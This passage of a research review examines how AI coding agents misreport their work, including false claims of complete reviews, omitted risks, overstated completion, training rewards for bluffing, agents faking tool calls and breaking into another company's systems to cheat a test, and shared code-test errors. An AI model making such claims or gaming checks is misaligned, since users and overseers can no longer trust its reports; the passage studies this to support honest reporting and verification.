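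Part of this pattern comes from how drift is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and drift can't be positive. Drift can rise more as the log departs from the plan, even if the agent never looks back at its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect. Scoring each session with a report from another session would show how much of the rise comes from the calculation.

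An agent that learns something from the code should change its plan. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and developers were no more likely to change the code of agents that had strayed further from their plans. Departing from a plan does harm when the agent still reports a step it dropped. In one session, an agent reported "Created PR #117", but its log showed only commands that inspected an earlier automated test run and read some files.

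### What a reader can learn from a report

A better test of omission is whether a reader can still answer questions about the work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, ran that test on 37 bug-fixing tasks. In four stages, they told the agent to investigate the bug, fix it, run the tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model picked out facts such as failures, decisions and risks from the full session record and wrote questions about them. Readers, also language models, then answered the same 4,799 questions from different materials.

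| What the reader had | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal window | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agent itself scored 93.6% when the researchers put the questions to a copy of its session. The owner could therefore get the information by asking the agent, at least while the session was still open, but would have to know what to ask.

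There was a similar gap when the work succeeded. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the final fix, readers of the reports scored 57.1% on questions about the last stage, while readers of the full record scored 91.9%. The agent had just been explicitly asked to assess the risks, so the gap can't be explained by the user not asking.

The questions came from the full record, which favours readers who have it, and some covered details that few supervisors need. One was about the names and purposes of two temporary test scripts, when the report had mentioned only a test with a stand-in for a database program. To see whether trivia explained the gap, the researchers had two models pick out questions that would matter to a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 questions that both picked, report readers scored 55.3% and full-record readers 91.4%. This shows that the gap isn't confined to obvious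 trivia. But because no human supervisor chose the questions, it doesn't show that supervisors lose nearly half of what they need.

Two of their cases show the difference between summarising and misleading. In the first, an agent working on the testing tool pytest temporarily removed its changes to compare test results with and without them. The command crashed after removing the changes but before running any tests. The agent restored its work, ran the comparison properly and reported only the final results. The report omitted the crash, but a reader would lose little by that, because the agent had repaired the damage and the comparison was sound.

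In the second, an agent fixing the web framework Django found a risk that was still there when it finished. On sites with certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of an ordinary logout. The reports left out what would trigger the error. A maintainer who knew about the risk might have asked for another change before accepting the fix.

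When Xu and colleagues extracted facts, they gave their highest importance rating to information whose absence could change a user's instructions or judgment. That is a good test for any omission. By this standard, the shop's agent can leave out which files it searched, but it should report a test it couldn't run.

Briefly mentioning a fact in a report may not be enough for readers to recover it. Two people examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover, and judged that the reports had mentioned more than half of them without enough detail to answer the question (55.4% by one person's labels and 59.2% by the other's, after weighting). In a follow-up experiment, adding a bare mention to a report didn't help readers. Adding the relevant evidence raised scores by 18.9 percentage points over the bare mention, although the researchers could see the answers when they chose that evidence.

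Agents could also improve their reports somewhat without making them longer, though most of the gap would remain. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, scores rose by about eight points. Asking it to target the kinds of information that reports usually lack gave no detectable further benefit.

The 37 tasks weren't a random sample, and the same model, HY4-preview, did the coding, wrote the questions and answered them. The researchers repeated the measurement on the same sessions, but had DeepSeek write, answer and grade new questions. They found a gap of 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7.

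### Reviews that agents never finished

Omission is most serious when it hides unfinished work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. They gave 12 models five review tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a check of cloud infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments program, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next weeks of work. Each task involved 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to lie and included a request to say how they had scoped their review.

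The researchers attempted each task 20 times with each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. Each commercial model could handle all of a task's files at once, so it could have read everything.

The rule for whether an agent had "touched" a file was lenient. A file counted if any of the agent's commands output even one line found only in that file, so an agent could touch a 500-line file by searching for one word. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

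A reviewer short of time may be right to read selectively, and doing so isn't dishonest, but the user needs to know about it. In the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. The first two kinds of report are misleading, and together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and about 55% of all 1,140 runs.

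The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways, as these results from 100 runs each show:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
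| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |

Some of the explicit claims were false. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments program and told the user it had read all of them, "not a sample". The defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it had never opened.

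Gaps that a report doesn't mention are harder to judge. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But compiling a file doesn't show the agent what's in it, and the agent had never seen the contents of 85 modules. A reader would probably think it had reviewed them all. In another run, Opus 5 read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and said so. It also said in one sentence that the 113 unread proofs in one folder were "the main gap in what I'm telling you", so the user knew where to look next.

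A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete reviews into these categories. It judged every case eight times and gave the same answer each time in 91.1% of them. This shows that the labels are mostly consistent, not that they are correct. Most of the disagreements were over whether a misleading report had made an explicit claim, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure.

### What the false claims concealed

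Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The difference is mostly because agents can't report what they haven't read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their command output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

The false claim itself didn't make the agents miss more defects. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, whose defects were harder to find. But their users knew the review had gaps. A user who reads that an agent checked every file, and sees no mention of a defect, will reasonably think the files are safer than they are.

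Even a true claim to have covered every file is weak evidence that the files are sound, because agents that touched every file still missed nearly a third of the defects. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent read less than half of the lines.

Others read the defective passage but missed the defect. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof, apparently because it recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. A reader could tell from a log that the model had opened the file, but not whether it had checked the argument.

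The researchers made the tasks demanding on purpose. They developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, and found that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. These percentages therefore don't show how often it happens in everyday work, where *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions.

### Sharing the reading among several agents

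If agents skip files because a review is long, dividing the work should help. Some coding tools let an agent start other agents, called subagents, that each do part of the task and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times on the same tasks, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
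| **Runs that touched every file** | 258 of 600 | 405 of 600 |
| **Planted defects reported** | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| **Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews** | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| **Misleading reports, as a share of all runs** | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The researchers conclude that subagents increase coverage but don't improve honesty. That is fair for the reviews that remained incomplete, where the share of misleading reports rose. But a user doesn't know in advance which reviews will be incomplete, so the total number of misleading reports matters more to them. Subagents cut that total by about a third because there were far fewer gaps to hide.

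The main agent may find the remaining gaps harder to notice, because it has to rely on its subagents' reports much as the shop owner relies on the main agent's. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

### Errors in one direction

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, for jobs such as translating scientific papers, and compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. Nine of the 61 reports claimed completion that the agent's own records contradicted: six of the 42 on building an agent from nothing, and three of the 19 on improving an existing one. The records didn't contradict any report that admitted partial failure. If the agents had simply lost track of long tasks, some reports should also have understated their success.

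Nine is a small number, and AI agents did the initial labelling, which the researchers then reviewed. Still, the pattern suggests that an owner can generally believe an agent that says it failed, and should reserve checking for claims of success.

### How training could reward false reports

The agent can see which files it opened, so lack of access doesn't explain these errors, just as it doesn't explain false claims that tests passed. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards work that looks finished, and describe two ways this could happen.

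One possible explanation for these false claims of completion is that whoever grades the model during training can't tell a convincing summary from completed work, and so rewards the summary. An honest report of a partial review might score lower than a false claim of a full one. The other is that training tasks were so short that models always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to claim completion would then have behaved like one that had learned to complete the work, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. Having graders inspect the log would address the first problem, and longer training tasks would address the second. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

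There is some support for the first. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. The ETH SRI Lab, a research group in Zurich, similarly says that language models used as agents "are trained to always find a way to 'succeed'".

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) deliberately produced the effect in small models. They showed a model a program and asked whether it was correct. The model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which a computer could check, or it could answer "correct" and be rewarded without any check. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" was therefore always rewarded, while the honest answer was rewarded only if the model found an input that made the program fail.

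The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that earn more than the average. Whether honesty pays therefore depends roughly on this ratio:

    ratio = (chance that an honest attempt succeeds × its reward) / reward for the bluff

Before this training, one of their coding models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. If a success earns 1 and the bluff earns 0.5, the ratio is 0.735 / 0.5 = 1.47, so honest answers earn more on average. If the bluff earns 0.8, the ratio is 0.92, and bluffing earns more.

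Bottman and Oblomkov tried seven set-ups involving code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No training run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest answer in at most 20% of the relevant cases. Runs below 1 usually collapsed, though a model near the threshold could escape if its honest attempts improved quickly enough. In one set of logic puzzles, the researchers could still read the right answer from a collapsed model's internal activity, even though training had taught it to give the other answer.

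A claim to have read 240 proofs resembles the bluff if the grader sees only the final report. The agent can write that claim in one sentence, whereas reading the proofs takes many steps and might use up its time. The experiment shows that this kind of reward can teach a model to bluff, but it used small models answering one question at a time, so it doesn't show that such a reward caused the false reports in OverclaimBench.

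### Training models to report honestly

Developers now measure false reports as a fault. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety documents that accompany new models) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour it found in coding work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log (2026)* describes Anthropic's examination of 886 sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5. Recurring faults included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

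Newer models do much better on some measures. In one test, Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

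Yet Fable 5 misled users in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The difference may be that a failed test leaves an error message in the session, whereas the agent can notice an unopened file only by comparing what it read with what it was supposed to read. If so, a model can become honest about visible failures and still be unreliable about what it left undone.

OpenAI's experience supports this. Smyth and colleagues report that, after the problems with o3, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so this doesn't prove that it failed. But the OverclaimBench tasks were long, not impossible, and a model that had learned to admit failure on impossible tasks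 might not have learned to admit that it stopped early.

Rewarding admissions too generously can cause false alarms. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised their ratio to 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A coding agent rewarded too much for confessing could likewise report problems that don't exist, and users would learn to ignore its warnings.

Changing the reward over time worked better. They first gave a large reward for honest answers that passed the check, then reduced it once the model had become good at finding them. On the harder logic puzzles, the model stayed honest in at least 67% of cases in all three attempts. When they used the smaller reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47% by the end.

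The published evidence on newer models is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company changed its grading during training. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags also cover behaviour other than false reporting, and OpenAI warns that models may act differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This differs from overstating finished work, but it shows that honesty doesn't necessarily improve with each release.

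Letting graders compare reports with logs would remove the easiest way to earn a reward for unfinished work. It could also give models a reason to tamper with the logs, which are useful for training or checking only if the agent can't write to them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

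## When code, tests and explanation share the same mistake

An agent can mislead its user even when it reports its work completely and honestly. Suppose the shop's agent misreads "more than 100" as "at least 100", so its code and test both give the discount to an order of exactly 100. It reports, "Orders of 100 or more now get the discount, as you asked. All tests pass." Only the words "as you asked" are wrong, and nothing else the agent produced contradicts them.

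This is an aligned failure, in which code and its tests or explanation agree with each other but are all wrong. The code, the test and the report all come from one reading of the request, so the owner would be mistaken to count them as three separate pieces of evidence. The owner never wrote "or more", so comparing the report with the original request would reveal the mistake, while comparing it with the code and the test would not.

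Konstantinou and colleagues argue that a model may misread something the same way in every task, or it may copy a mistake from code already in the conversation. To find out which, the owner could open several fresh sessions, give each one only the original request, and ask whether an order of exactly 100 gets the discount. If every session answers yes, the model consistently misunderstands the request, and asking again won't help. If most answer no, the agent's test and report probably copied an early mistake.

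### Mistakes a model makes every time

Language models choose words with some randomness, so many methods of catching errors involve asking a model the same question several times and treating the answer as suspect if it keeps changing.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that such methods miss. They recorded a model's answer with the randomness switched off, then took 15 more answers with it switched on. They call an error self-consistent if

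    answer 1 = answer 2 = ... = answer 15 = original answer

and the original answer is wrong. The equals sign here means "has the same meaning as", so the wording may vary. If even one of the 15 answers differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent.

Researchers used trivia and science questions to count two kinds of error: self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer when asked again, and inconsistent errors, where its answer changes. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models were therefore wrong less often overall, but asking them again would expose a smaller share of their errors.

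The researchers then tested four kinds of error detector on four models. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| How much the meaning varies over repeated answers | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
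| How probable the model found its own words | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| The model's opinion on whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

The first row follows almost directly from the definition, since a detector that relies on variation can't find errors that never vary. It can even do worse than guessing, because correct answers sometimes vary a little. The third row is more relevant to the shop owner, who might ask the agent, "Are you sure?" The model's assessment of its own answer helped somewhat, but it was least reliable on the errors that would also be missed by repeating the question.

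The questions were short and factual, and the models were much weaker than current ones, so the figures don't apply directly to coding agents. They do show why a model's consistency is a poor substitute for checking its answer against something else.

### When a model's programs disagree

If two programs for the same task give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find errors without knowing the right answer.

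They define a model's *incoherence* on a task as the chance that two of its programs, picked at random, disagree on a randomly chosen input. Its *error* is the chance that one such program gives the wrong output. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, and each of those has a probability equal to the error, so

    incoherence ≤ 2 × error

Suppose the owner asks for the discount function ten times, and seven of the programs use `>=` while three use `>`. On an order of exactly 100, the error is 0.7. Two programs picked at random (possibly the same one twice) disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, which is below the limit of 1.4. The owner can see from the disagreement that something is wrong, although a majority vote would choose the wrong version. If all ten programs use `>=`, the error is 1 and incoherence is 0, so this method can't detect the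 mistake.

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models each write ten programs per task for 590 small Python tasks from two collections, MBPP and HumanEval, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. Disagreement between the programs' outputs revealed 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors, and 66% of those in HumanEval. When a task has only one correct behaviour, disagreement means that at least one program is wrong. But if a request leaves something open, such as how to round a price, two acceptable programs may disagree.

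With GPT-4o, comparing just two programs revealed 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks, comparing ten revealed 72%, and comparing fifty revealed 81%. Using fifty programs cost about $44 for the whole collection, compared with about $9 for ten.

When a model's programs never disagreed, they gave wrong outputs 19% of the time on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of the remaining errors may come from unclear task descriptions or mistakes in the reference programs. The rest are the coding equivalent of self-consistent errors. Agreement between samples is therefore some evidence that a program is correct, but Valentin and colleagues' results give much stronger reason to act on disagreement than to trust agreement.

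The choice of inputs also matters, because the shop's `>` and `>=` versions give different results only when the total is exactly 100.

### Different authors can make the same mistake

People share mistakes too. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions together and taking the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

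Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that examined radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified anti-missile system. They worked separately, using the same carefully tested specification. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

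Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. To find out whether they failed independently, the researchers used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more should fail together by chance:

    P(two or more fail) = 1 - P(none fail) - P(exactly one fails)

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written programs on one million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

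Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot 180. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson had suspected from the start that people working separately would make the same errors, for example in handling boundary conditions, and the shop's `>=` is also a boundary mistake.

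Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had misdescribed their work. Their original conclusion was fairly modest. They said the result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions might still be better than one, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

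*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. It tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same kind of entry test. The programs again failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, in 429 cases out of a million rather than about 115.

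The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs from different companies' tools, in different languages, made this error and often failed on exactly the same inputs. But none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed at all.

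Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times by itself. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, probably because at least two of their members had made the same mistake about circles, which a majority vote can't correct.

Programs may be more likely to share mistakes on edge cases, such as the largest or smallest allowed value. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by 12 models for 224 programming-contest problems. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, compared with 71.8% on edge cases. Programs by the same model were the most alike, and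 changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

Five programs voting together were fully correct 91% of the time, compared with 88% for a single program. Nogueira and colleagues calculate that this was only 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the share was 24%. An owner who asks the same model for five versions of the discount function therefore gets much less protection than five versions that fail independently would provide.

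These results seem to conflict with a finding by Tan and colleagues. When one of their models made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another family consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The type of question may explain the difference. A trivia question has many possible wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong will often give different ones. But an order of exactly 100 either gets the discount or doesn't, so any two models that get this case wrong must give the same wrong answer.

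### Mistakes copied from the conversation

Other shared mistakes start as an error the model wouldn't usually make but then copies into its test. Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much harm this does.

They used five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two from OpenAI, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from three collections of Python problems, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The experiment had four steps:

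1. Each model wrote ten programs for every task.
2. The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave wrong outputs. They discarded any that failed more than half of the collection's own tests, then kept the one that failed the fewest tests for each task.
3. The model wrote tests for the faulty program in one of two ways. Either it continued the conversation in which it had written the program, or it started a fresh session and saw only the task description.
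4. The researchers ran the tests on the faulty program and on a correct one. They counted a fault as caught only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

Tests from the fresh sessions caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. The fresh sessions did better for all five models, with gains ranging from 7.9 percentage points for Llama to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

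Both rates are low partly because the second step removed the easy faults. In ordinary use, either kind of test would presumably catch a larger share of faults, so the difference between 25% and 14% is more informative than either figure alone. The tasks were also small and self-contained, unlike most of what a coding agent edits.

When Konstantinou and colleagues added the faulty program to the task description, the share of faults the tests caught fell by an average of 13.2 percentage points. When they removed the description and left only the program, it fell by another 1.9 points, which wasn't statistically significant for any model. Once the models had the code, also having the actual request made hardly any difference to the share of faults caught. For the shop, this would mean that keeping "more than 100" in the conversation isn't enough, because the model may take the rule from its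 own `>=`.

The researchers checked several other explanations for the gap:

- **Number of tests.** Writing more tests didn't close it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code and reviewed its own tests, it produced 7,789 of them, compared with 4,374 from the descriptions alone, and still caught fewer faults.
- **Coverage.** This is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. For Haiku it was 97.4% in the continued conversation and 97.3% in the fresh session, so the tests were running almost all of the code either way.
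- **Vague requests.** On MBPP, the researchers made the task descriptions deliberately less precise. Tests written from these weaker descriptions still caught more faults than tests written from the original description and the code together.

The shop example helps explain the coverage result. A single test with an order of 100 runs the line containing `>=`, so that line counts as covered even if the test expects the wrong result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found that coverage of faulty code was only weakly related to whether the tests caught the fault. A report that tests cover 97% of the code should therefore add little to the owner's confidence.

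The difference more likely lies in the test oracle, the part of a test that states the correct result. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written from the description often tried fewer inputs on which the faulty and correct programs differed, yet caught more faults. They didn't check the oracles directly, but this result would fit if models that had seen the code chose revealing inputs and then recorded the faulty program's answer as the correct one. *TestPrism* (2026) did examine oracles, in 286 failed attempts by models to write good tests. Half of these failed mainly because of faulty checks, compared with 34.6% that left relevant behaviour untested.

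More elaborate prompting didn't solve the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues tried having the model summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct its own tests. With the code in view, all three methods caught fewer faults than the plain task description, by 13.4 to 15.5 percentage points on average. A summary that described `>=` as "applies the discount at 100 and above" would restate the mistake in words, and the test would then repeat it.

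More capable models may not be safer in this respect. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models trained to reason tended to write more tests that counted the bug as correct behavior when they saw faulty code, and more useful tests when they saw corrected code. They seem to analyze the code they are given more thoroughly, which helps only if that code is right.

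The remedy is to write the test before the code, or somewhere the code can't influence it. The study of over-editing described earlier found that agents often do the reverse. A fresh session also loses its advantage if someone pastes the agent's report into it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a separate test writer can inherit a misreading from the first agent's explanation as well as from its code or tests. The owner should give the new session the original request and leave out the sentence about "orders of 100 or more".

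### What a passing test is worth

The owner can use these detection rates to work out how much "All tests pass" should raise their confidence. Suppose 80 of every 100 programs from a model are correct, and correct programs always pass their tests. The increase in confidence then depends on how many of the 20 faulty programs the tests catch.

| How the tests were made | Faulty programs caught | Faulty programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are correct |
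|---|---|---|---|
| From the description, in a fresh session (25%) | 5 | 15 | 80 / 95 = 84% |
| After the code, in the same session (14%) | 2.8 | 17.2 | 80 / 97.2 = 82% |
| With every mistake shared (0%) | 0 | 20 | 80 / 100 = 80% |

Before seeing any test results, the owner was 80% confident. A pass raises that confidence by four percentage points in the first case, two in the second and none in the third. These figures are pessimistic because the 25% and 14% apply to faults that are hard to catch. Tests that caught 80% of faults would leave four faulty programs among the 84 that passed, so confidence would rise to 95%.

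The explanation may give the owner no further evidence of whether the program is right. If the agent derives the explanation from the code, the two will match whether the program is right or wrong.

The assumption that correct programs always pass is too optimistic. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from specifications alone, then ran them on correct programs written by people. The programs passed only 30% to 56% of the time. A test suite can reject a correct program because the suite contains a mistake or requires something the specification doesn't mention.

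Because of this, passing the tests can be evidence that a program is faulty. Claude Fable 5's suites passed 55.9% of the correct programs and caught only 13.0% of the faulty ones. Out of 80 correct and 20 faulty programs, about 45 correct and 17 faulty ones would pass, so the owner's confidence that a program is correct would fall from 80% to 72% after a pass. GLM-5.2's suites caught 83.5% of the faulty programs, and the same calculation gives 91%. The Fable figure is uncertain because its faulty programs came from only seven projects. The models also wrote these suites without fitting them to any program, whereas an agent usually adjusts its code and tests until they agree, which makes both correct and faulty programs more likely to pass.

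### Do a model's own tests catch anything?

In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared three things a model can produce for a programming problem: an explanation of how to solve it, a program, and a set of test cases. They used 200 problems, with official solutions and tests, from the programming-contest site AtCoder.

When a model wrote the tests for its own programs, choosing the inputs and working out the expected outputs, the programs' measured accuracy was up to 40% higher than on the official tests. When the model chose only the inputs and the official solution supplied the outputs, measured accuracy was at most 5% higher. This suggests that easy inputs were the smaller problem, and that the models' expected outputs often contained the same errors as their programs' outputs. Part of the difference may also arise because a model picks simpler inputs when it has to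 work out the answers itself. For some of the hardest problems, a model solved none of them according to the official tests but still passed its own tests.

The models' explanations were no more independent. Zhang and colleagues found that giving a model its own explanation before it wrote the program helped little, and a flawed explanation could make the program worse. Explanations written by people helped much more. This suggests that the model's explanation mostly restated what it would have put into the program anyway.

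However, the programs failed some of the self-written tests, so those tests did uncover some errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are still worth using. Konstantinou's result supports this, since even tests written straight after the faulty code caught about 14% of difficult faults. A model can make a slip in its code and still correctly describe what the code should do. In that case, working through an example may be enough to expose the slip.

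Models could also recognise some of their own failures. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether programs were correct, and it judged its own programs more accurately on the hardest problems, where most of its programs were wrong. But it was more inclined to call its own programs correct than those of another model, QwQ-32B.

Self-written tests are therefore more useful for improving the code than for reassuring the owner afterwards. In the earlier example of 100 programs, suppose the tests catch 5 of the 20 faulty ones. If the agent repairs those five properly before it reports, the owner receives 85 correct programs instead of 80. The agent can then truthfully report "All tests pass" for all 100 programs, including the 15 that are still faulty.

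## Edited documents and undisclosed changes

The shop owner can run the discount code on an order of exactly 100, but documents usually have no tests to run. Suppose the shop's returns page says:

    We may refuse a return if the item is worn.
    Refunds usually arrive within 14 days.

The owner asks an agent to polish the wording, and gets back:

    We refuse returns of worn items.
    Refunds arrive within 14 days.

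The agent reports, "I tightened the wording of the returns page. The policy is unchanged." The new version is shorter and reads well, but it removes the shop's discretion over worn items and promises every refund within 14 days. This won't crash any program, so the owner may not find out until a customer complains about a late refund.

Researchers have measured how often models damage documents. They have done much less to measure whether the accompanying messages admit it.

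### Measuring damage without reading every version

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. Each of its 310 sets of material contains a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

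Nobody could read every edited version, so the researchers paired each task with an instruction to reverse it:

1. A model edits the document. For example, it splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a fresh session, the model receives the result and an instruction to undo the edit, such as merging the files back together in date order.
3. A program compares the rebuilt document with the original.
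4. The model starts another pair of edits from the rebuilt document, so any damage carries over.

A perfect model would recover the original every time. The main experiment used ten pairs, or 20 edits.

For step 3, the researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field. The recipe program bases 40% of the score on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients doesn't.

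A model could cheat by ignoring both instructions and returning the original document. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them, and only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### What happened over 20 edits

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
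|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

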